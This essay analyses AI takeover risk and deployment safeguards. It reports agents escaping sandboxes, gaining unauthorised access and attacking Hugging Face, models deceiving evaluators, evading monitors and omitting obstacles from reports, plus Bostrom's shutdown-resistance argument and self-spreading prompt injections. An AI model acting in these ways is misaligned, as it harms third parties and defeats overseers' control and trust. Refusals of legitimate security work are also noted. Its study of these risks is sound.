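In all these cases, the attacker writes the text but doesn't determine how far it can spread. If *q* is 2.3%, an outbreak of the same text dies out when each agent reaches 20 others but can grow when each reaches 50. The companies that build and connect agents determine *k*, what agents remember, and whether they can delete files or send money. In one test, Gu and colleagues' agents took about 23 rounds to reach 90% infection when their albums held two images, and about 18 rounds when the albums held ten.

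How agents communicate also affects how an attack spreads. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which hostile prompts passed between cooperating agents and spread faster when all the agents shared one message history. Labelling messages from agents significantly reduced the spread when the researchers combined it with other defences. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites work showing that the shape of a network affects how false information travels through it.

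Companies can also lower *q*. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser worked 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and never in 129 scenarios with them. Even zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At 50 contacts per agent, that rate is still enough for an outbreak. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* makes the same point about a forum where every agent reads every post, so *k* grows with the number of members. Even the most resistant model in its comparison passes the threshold once the forum has more than ten agents.

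This favours the view that deployment matters more than the prompt, but makes that view less reassuring. When one company connects an agent to its database, it chooses the agent's access and suffers the consequences itself. In an outbreak, thousands of companies each choose a small part of *k*, and much of the damage from a careless choice falls on others. Suppose every agent reaches 20 others, 97% of agents run a model with Argon's rate and 3% run one with Nemotron's. The average *q* is then just over 5%, and *k* × *q* passes 1. Even a company that had carefully chosen the best model would be part of a network in which an outbreak could grow, because of other companies' choices.

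A well-defended agent can also do harm without being compromised. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how one hijacked agent might write something false into a shared environment, where agents that are working correctly act on it and amplify the effect. For example, if the hijacked agent posts convincing but false news of a bank's collapse, other agents may sell the bank's shares, and the falling price gives still more agents a reason to sell. Defending each of these agents against prompt injection wouldn't stop them, because none of them has obeyed a hostile instruction.

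Defenders may also have little time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that a classic computer worm reached most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. A text that spreads only when people exchange documents would take much longer, giving defenders a chance to spot it if they are looking. Amazon's users had the destructive instruction on their computers for six days before anyone raised the alarm.

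## Would a far more capable AI need only an instruction?

A hostile text can spread between agents only through connections that people have made. The deployment view depends on limits like this. People decide what a system can reach, and a bad instruction can't do more damage than that access allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system far more intelligent than people could obtain whatever access its goal required, and that even a harmless-sounding goal could then be ruinous.

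### A goal taken literally

Bostrom begins by separating intelligence from goals. A system could be superb at planning and still have a final goal that most people would find pointless. His example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were clever enough, it would turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips or machines for making them. People would die because its goal left out everything else they cared about, not because it hated them.

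*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) adapts the scenario to the models behind chatbots, which learn to choose the piece of text that best fits what came before. In Baum's version, which he offers as an illustration and not a prediction, an advanced model takes over the world and converts its resources into a giant factory for choosing text.

Bostrom also argued that systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, an idea he called instrumental convergence. A machine that is switched off can't make paperclips, cure a disease or win at chess, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. So are money, computing power and energy. Witt's imagined prompt makes survival the system's only goal, but if Bostrom is right, "make paperclips" would lead to the same behaviour.

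Limiting the goal doesn't obviously solve the problem. Suppose a system is told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips and maximizes only the probability that it has done so. After one count, it puts that probability at 99.9%. Better cameras would raise it to 99.99%, so the system takes them, and then takes more computers to check the cameras. But if it also gave taking other people's property a penalty equal to even one percentage point of probability, it would not take the cameras, because they add only 0.09 points. The argument therefore depends on a system that pursues one goal and gives almost no weight to anything else.

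Current models don't usually behave like that. If someone asks a chatbot for paperclips, it suggests where to buy them. The agents that spent days trying to fool a test scorer in July 2026 came closer, though OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be unusually persistent.

### A system that doesn't obey

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful system to stop obeying instructions, unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, which obeys its instruction too literally. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) summarises their argument that developers are growing models they don't understand and correcting them with training and standing instructions, and that at some point a model will become powerful enough to ignore those corrections and pursue an agenda nobody can predict. Soares told Albergotti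 that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

If they are right, a carefully worded prompt would be no safer than Witt's.

Their argument depends on the system getting access that nobody gave it. They hold that the world is now so networked that no kill switch could stop such a system. They also think that locking it in a vault with no network connection would fail, because it would manipulate people into giving it a way out, perhaps without their realising it. An isolated computer is the best barrier the deployment view has to offer, and on their account it would work only if the people around it could resist manipulation.

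They expect all this to happen quickly. In The Spectator's account of the book, a transistor can switch a billion times a second while a human synapse fires at most 100 times, and a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. But much of what a takeover would need can't be sped up by thinking faster. Cells in a laboratory would grow no faster, and a supplier that takes a week to deliver equipment would still take a week. Speed would help most with work done entirely on computers, such as hacking.

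Albergotti thinks the outcome is possible but probably very unlikely, and complains that it can't be disproved. He also cites an anonymous computational physicist who argues that a system would stay flawed because it corrects its mistakes with the same imperfect judgement that produced them. The physicist expects it to be especially flawed at things nobody designed it for, such as conquering the planet. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could be perfect, but it would only have to make fewer serious mistakes than the people trying to stop it.

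### Does Witt's inference hold?

Witt's scenario doesn't require a superintelligence. He imagines somebody typing the prompt into a leading model "in a year or two or three", and supports each step with a different expert's work.

Witt's evidence on jailbreaks comes from Leonard Tang, who runs the testing company Haize Labs. Tang's team sends models millions of malicious prompts and has got them to produce violent video, an audio incitement to violence and other forbidden material. Witt concludes that blocking his imagined prompt would never work. The evidence does show that blocking sometimes fails, and AISI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol have since strengthened that evidence. The prompt might not even need a jailbreak, because it asks for nothing illegal and wouldn't obviously be stopped by a classifier that looks for weapons and malicious software. Tang's own concern is that AI is "sometimes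 too dumb to understand what it's doing", and he isn't worried about runaway superintelligence.

The evidence on deception comes from Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research. In one of his tests, a model advises the head of an invented company that wants to meet climate targets and make as much money as possible. Between 1% and 5% of the time, the model tampers with the data to sway the decision. When Hobbhahn told GPT-5 that a single goal was its only measure of success, it deceived people more than 20% of the time. An early version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless, did so almost 30% of the time.

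Witt applies the 20% figure to his own prompt because the wording is nearly the same. But Apollo designed these situations to make goals conflict, so its rates don't show how often such conflicts come up in ordinary use. Falsifying a supplier's emissions data is also very different from hiding from people who want to turn the system off. The real rate could be higher, since Hobbhahn has noticed that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. It could also be lower if a model treats an obviously artificial problem as a game.

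For a catastrophe, the exact rate probably matters less than whether the lies work, since one in five is enough if many people try the prompt. But Hobbhahn could often find the point where a model decided to deceive, because its reasoning said it would have to "fudge the numbers". A model whose overseers can read its plans isn't yet very good at deception, though Hobbhahn fears that this will change as models improve.

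### What a time horizon measures

The remaining step in Witt's argument is that a system that can complete a research project lasting weeks or months would find some way to stay switched on. He bases this on METR's time horizons, which people often misread.

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

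*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of *b*.

A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their odds of success also differ between tasks near the horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails.

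A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a system that has to avoid being caught. An agent can retry a programming test it fails, but a failed escape attempt may alert its owner. If *b* is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

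### How Witt's forecast turned out

In October 2025, Witt wrote that the best systems should sometimes manage eight-hour tasks within a year, if the length kept doubling about every seven months. It happened sooner, according to METR's estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimated horizons as three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

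These figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The May figure is therefore good evidence that Witt's eight hours was too cautious, but we can't tell from it by how much.

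The horizon grew from three hours to 16 in nine months, doubling about every four months. If that pace continued, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, a little over a year after it reached 16. By this measure, Witt's timetable isn't absurd.

Equal multiples don't necessarily represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth on METR's chart took less improvement than it appeared to, but this doesn't apply to the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

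### From software tests to real work

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, the METR researcher whose work Witt relies on for this step, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

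In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker when a task needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

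Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those taking four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He seems right about the present gap, since OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 16 hours. But in March those success rates were 23% and 13%, so agents are also improving quickly at real work.

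An attempt to escape human control would be more like the messy tasks, because it would have no clear specification or automatic score and would depend on judging what people will notice. Hacking is the exception, because an agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and training on tasks with checkable answers has produced some of the largest gains.

### What Witt's evidence leaves out

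The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. The other two kinds of evidence don't measure it either. Tang, Hobbhahn and METR all gave the systems they tested whatever the test required, so their results can't show what access a system could get for itself.

They also don't show whether it could keep going without human help, which is one of RAND's conditions for extinction. METR's evaluations need a good deal of help from staff, who choose the software that connects each model to its tools and often have to restart runs because equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. None of the three measured how well defenders would respond.

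A dishonest software engineer meets all of Witt's conditions. Nobody can reliably block bad ideas from reaching him, he lies when it suits him, and he can finish a project that takes months. If somebody ordered him never to let anyone stop him, he might do some damage before the police stopped him, but he probably wouldn't end the world. An AI system could be much more dangerous because it might copy itself, work faster or find vulnerabilities that no person would. The argument depends on these abilities, and Witt's three experts did not measure most of them.

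Witt comes close to conceding the point. Near the end, he writes that AI definitely could wipe us out, but only if you "give it a pathogen research lab, the wrong safety guidelines and enough intelligence". Whether an AI has the lab and the wrong guidelines depends on decisions about how to deploy it.

### Intelligence and power

The missing step is the main objection in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that safety depends on controlling power. They also doubt that anyone would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of anything important, because people trust a system with large jobs only after it has done small ones well. If an assistant emptied a colleague's desk when told to fetch some paperclips, nobody would let it run a factory.

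That is a strong reply to Bostrom's literal-minded machine. It works less well against a system that understands what people want and pretends to want it too, because such a system would do the small jobs perfectly. Hobbhahn has observed that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which is a mild version of this problem.

According to Witt, LeCun considers discussions of existential risk ridiculous and calls AI "an amplifier of human intelligence". In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring with it a drive to dominate; evolution gave that drive to some social animals, and engineers needn't build it into machines. Bostrom could accept that, because the system he describes resists being turned off in order to finish its task, not out of a wish to dominate anyone. To answer Bostrom, LeCun would have to show that engineers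 can reliably build systems that put other considerations above the task.

Baum tried to assess the danger by listing what a takeover might require. He took seven characteristics from earlier theoretical work: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, economic productivity and dangerous goals. His simplified model of the risk is

*R* = *P*_T(C1…C6) × *P*_K(C7).

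The first factor is the chance that a system with the first six characteristics, which are all abilities, could take over. The second is the chance that its goals would lead it to do so with catastrophic results. Baum stresses that the list may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

A prompt mainly affects the second factor. Suppose it raises the chance of dangerous goals from 1% to 100%. If the system has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to take over, the risk rises from one in 100 million to one in a million. If that chance is one in two, the risk rises from one in 200 to one in two.

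But a system that capable would be dangerous even without Witt's prompt, because ordinary requests could also give it a dangerous goal, so blocking one sentence about avoiding shutdown would hardly help.

In July 2024, Baum judged that language models fell well short of what a takeover might need. He thought the limits of the technology might prevent future models from reaching that level too, but he saw some risk because experts disagreed about those limits and models had already surprised their makers. He recommended watching for changes in the seven characteristics and waiting for warning signs before adopting more aggressive rules.

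Some signs have appeared since then. The 2026 incidents involved hacking and attempts to manipulate people. On self-improvement, Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. People still direct that research, and the weak results on judgement are a reason to doubt that current models could plan a takeover. Baum's conclusion probably still holds, but by a smaller margin than in 2024.

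### Does access stay a human decision?

People who favour the deployment view can't dismiss self-acquired access as science fiction, because their most detailed framework allows for it. Stix and colleagues' state of vulnerability includes systems that "could independently acquire" the necessary access. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access and permissions. An administrator would still decide whether to approve such a request, but the system's manipulation would largely determine the decision.

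The 2026 incidents partly support this concern, because OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, although Hugging Face locked them out. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly call this an early, clumsy version of what they expect, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also fairly call it a failure that better security would have prevented.

They disagree about what happens as capability grows. If defences improve at least as fast as the AI systems they are meant to contain, people will keep deciding what AI can reach, and a bad prompt will remain dangerous mainly where somebody has been careless. If a capable enough AI can defeat any barrier people can build, careful deployment only works for less capable ones. Defenders will have AI too, as Hugging Face did, but Bengio told Witt that relying on one AI to restrain another is "a recipe for accidents" when the AI you are trying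 to control is far superior. He wants developers to build powerful, honest systems first and use them to oversee the rest.

Even if no system breaks out, people could still lose control over what AI can access. Baum describes a gradual takeover in which businesses hand more and more of the economy to AI because it works well, until nobody can remove the systems without serious failures and suffering. Each company would have freely chosen what access to grant, and no prompt would have caused the takeover.

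METR's chart can't settle the dispute, however long the tasks on it become. It would be more useful to measure how often each new generation of agents gets past barriers that competent people actively maintain. A falling rate would support Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for the systems tested. If the rate kept rising despite better defences, it would be much harder to argue that agents have only the access people choose to give them.

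## Which deployment decisions change the risk?

People still decide who can use today's AI models, what the models can access and how closely to monitor them. OpenAI and Anthropic revised these decisions repeatedly in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong, so there is now some evidence of their benefits and drawbacks.

### Who may use a model

Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations as Mythos 5. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, it sent Fable 5 users' questions on a few sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

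Vetting keeps most malicious prompts from reaching the less restricted version. If a malicious user sends the prompt to Fable 5 instead and the classifier flags it, the answer comes from Opus 4.8, which can do less harm. In a test of writing exploits, Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 points out of 16, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still needs its own safeguards, because without them it could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a general description, compared with 1% when they were in place.

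Innocent users bear much of the burden of these safeguards. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes react to harmless requests. A biologist who sets off the classifier by mistake gets a weaker model's answer, which is better than a refusal.

Anthropic gives a good reason for checking people as well as their prompts. Breaking into a network is routine work for security testers hired by its owner, and whether it is a crime depends on who does it and with whose permission. A criminal can falsely claim permission in a prompt. A classifier can't check the claim, but someone who verifies the customer's identity and employer has a better chance of catching the lie.

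OpenAI vets security specialists through its Daybreak programme. According to The Next Web, the Blue tier gives them general-purpose models without the system-level cyber safeguards, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for defensive work. A smaller Red tier is for authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme in August, when many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models.

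Access limits became more important in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited what the public version would do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to secure their systems.

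A vetted group becomes harder to police as it grows. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) claims that access to Mythos widened to 150 organisations in June, and that a Discord group had already got in by guessing the model's web address with the help of a contractor's access. That account may be wrong, but if each of 150 organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one would is about 78% (1 − 0.99^150). Vetting would still help, because most malicious people would never find the leak.

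No one has measured how many attacks these schemes prevent. The evidence for them comes from tests of what the models can do without restrictions. Those tests don't measure how many of the people Anthropic and OpenAI turned away meant harm.

### What an agent may touch

Limits on an agent's access work even if nobody recognises a bad prompt. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. He applies this to ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to new input.

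The quickest way to build an agent that pays a company's invoices is to give it the finance department's bank login, but then one hostile invoice could empty the account. Stix and colleagues would have the company first ask whether the agent needs each tool, then list everything the tool makes possible, and then restrict it through permissions. This agent needs to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to add suppliers or change their bank details. If the company withholds those powers and the bank caps the agent's payments at $5,000 a day, an attacker who controls the agent for 30 days before anyone notices can cause a loss of at most $150,000, all of it to known suppliers.

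The cap is inconvenient when a legitimate bill comes to $8,000, because a person has to approve it. Approval works best for large or irreversible actions. If an agent asked for approval 400 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to read, an employee would spend more than three hours on them and would probably start approving without reading. If only ten of those actions were irreversible, checking just those would take five minutes.

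The bank's software should block any payment that a person hasn't approved. Training an agent to ask first isn't enough, as Operator's unwanted purchase showed.

Least privilege is harder to apply to general-purpose tools. Rescorla notes that some tools let an agent run any command on a computer as though it were the user, which makes their safety very difficult to judge. A company that wants a versatile assistant will be tempted to give it such a tool.

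Isolation limits a model's access to the outside world. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It later had teams of agents try to break out of the sandboxes. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which leaves open the possibility of routes that take some effort.

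One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A company that sets up its sandbox correctly can therefore still be exposed because another organisation hasn't released a fix.

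### Records and monitoring

Monitoring gives people a chance to stop harm that has already begun. Anthropic keeps all traffic with its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' services. It told CyberScoop that it won't use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. If somebody reports a jailbreak three weeks after it first appeared, Anthropic can search for everyone who has used it. But someone who spreads a weapons project over six months leaves only about the last month on record, unless something raises an alarm earlier. Customers also have to trust Anthropic with a month of prompts that may contain trade secrets and would be valuable to a thief.

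OpenAI uses a faster system to watch for dangerous activity, in which activation classifiers like those in its commercial products pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. If the activity appears to violate a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Making a pause the default is sensible, because in June on-call staff dismissed an alarm about the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face.

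An hour might have been quick enough in that case, since the agents took several hours to gain administrator access. But a fast response helps little if the monitors miss the activity. AISI's staff stopped their agents within an hour of an alert, but this was three days after the misbehaviour began.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

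### Why training and testing count

A company could cause a disaster before it sells access to a model, however well it restricts its customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't working for a customer. OpenAI says it uses sandboxes in both training and testing to carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation, so a gap in a sandbox can expose outsiders to harm during either.

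Training can also create risk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make rewarded behavior more likely. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI's timeline of the incident begins with a training run, which he suspects is the key to what went wrong. If the reward depends only on reaching a goal, training may make a model that reached it by breaking out of its sandbox more likely to break out again.

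Models in training and testing also tend to have fewer safeguards than products. If OpenAI is right that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a released product. Counting deployment only from the release date would leave out this riskier period.

### The pauses of 2026

Pausing a model stops it from acting on any prompt, harmless or dangerous. This only postpones the danger unless the developer fixes something before restarting the model.

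Anthropic halted its cyber tests in July, when it began the review that uncovered Claude's three break-ins. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards required substantial engineering work and that the largest planned training runs remained on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large run on 28 August under new security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

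Those requirements didn't stop a research model from exploiting a configuration error in September and gaining limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the 11-day pause, it ran the escape exercise that exposed the flaw in Brotli. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred. It has also been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

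The September pause looks worthwhile, because the exercise found real escape routes even after OpenAI had strengthened its defences once. The pause delayed training on the affected models by 11 days and took up staff time. A model trained without any internet access may also be worse at tasks that need it, although OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much worse.

OpenAI also held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

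Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that most paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-6.2 from launch, but with stricter cyber limits than before. OpenAI concedes that these limits make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, only a small group approved for Daybreak Red could get a version that refuses less. Before expanding the model's use internally, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

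OpenAI had reasons for the stricter limits. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. However, no model defeated a fully protected target in separate tests by Irregular.

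The release of GPT-6.2 Astra still looks somewhat premature. In early tests the model resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to adjust what the model refuses. It was also more likely to leave obstacles out of reports on its work, a fault similar to one that had held back GPT-6.1. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular escape attempts, but expects that to change. Leaving out obstacles and evading monitors both weaken the oversight that is supposed to make up for the model's greater abilities.

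### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't vet users, keep their prompts, or pause or switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also train away the model's refusals. The remaining safeguards are the limits that each user sets on the model's access and the defences of whatever an attacker targets.

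Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, have historically lagged by around six months to a year, although he notes that the newest are competitive on some measurements. An open model as capable overall as GPT-6 Astra would arrive in about January 2027 if the lag were four months, or September 2027 if it were a year. Both dates are rough, because a general measure of ability may not match skill at hacking.

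Restrictions on a closed model therefore delay attackers until an open model catches up. Four months is long enough to repair a web browser that updates itself, but probably too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. This delay is the best argument for giving defenders early access, and it makes the refusals they often receive more worrying. If a company also withholds its model from defenders during that time, they gain nothing from the delay.

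Open models also have benefits. Hugging Face used one to investigate the attack on its servers when commercial models refused to help. Customers can run an open model without sending confidential data to its developer, and Rescorla considers open models from trusted developers essential to reducing the risk of malicious ones. But nobody can undo the publication of weights, so someone other than the developer should check the model first, as with an agent's irreversible actions.

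### Regulating models or regulating uses

Some laws put duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act does so for general-purpose models, and Stix and colleagues note that its code of practice treats loss of control as a risk developers must assess and reduce. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control. The export directive of June 2026 was much blunter because it applied to two named models regardless of how people used them.

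Other rules apply to what people do with AI, whichever model they use. A financial regulator could require human approval for large payments by any AI agent, and a health regulator could require hospitals to keep backups that no agent can delete. Laws against hacking already cover criminals who use chatbots, and rules on ordering synthetic DNA apply whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model or a textbook.

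Rescorla argues for this approach on the grounds that sophisticated users will always be able to misuse a model, by getting around its safeguards or using an open one, so governments should concentrate on the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing supports the same conclusion. Rules on use also cover small models that fall below a law's computing threshold. Because the export directive ignored use, it took Fable 5 away from people who were repairing their own software.

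The case for regulating developers is partly practical. A handful of companies make the most capable closed models, while millions of organisations may use them, many without security staff. The developer knows most about what its model can do and can protect every customer with one repair. Rules on use would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in any relevant sense and had no say in how OpenAI trained its agents. Only a duty on the developer could have required better isolation.

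Restrictions set by deployers and duties on developers suit different dangers. I expect a bank's payment limits to stop more accidents than any duty on the developer of the bank's model, but no safeguard added at deployment can replace a duty to secure training runs.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

OpenAI made its pauses voluntarily. It has promised to slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable. Critics argue that competition will weaken such promises.

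Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's pause would cost a company $500 million in sales lost to a rival and prevent $800 million of expected damage, only $50 million of which would fall on the company. The pause would be worth it for society as a whole, but the company would lose $450 million. If a law made both companies pause, neither could take the other's customers, and much of the $500 million cost would disappear.

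Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into riskier settings with wider access. OpenAI clearly faces such pressure. Bloomberg reports that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI advertised the model as cheaper than Anthropic's best model and better on a test of professional work. Both companies have said it would make sense to pace development, which suggests that neither wants to slow down alone.

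So far, competition has not removed the limits. OpenAI scrapped one release and accepted that its next model would be less useful for security work, even though defenders were already complaining about refusals. But it did so within months of a public embarrassment, when customers and governments were watching closely. A better test will come if a rival gains customers by refusing fewer requests at a time when they are paying less attention.

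A binding rule would reduce that temptation, but only for the companies it covers. If a developer in another country can publish the weights of a comparable model four months later, the law will delay wide access to those capabilities by only four months, the same as a voluntary limit.
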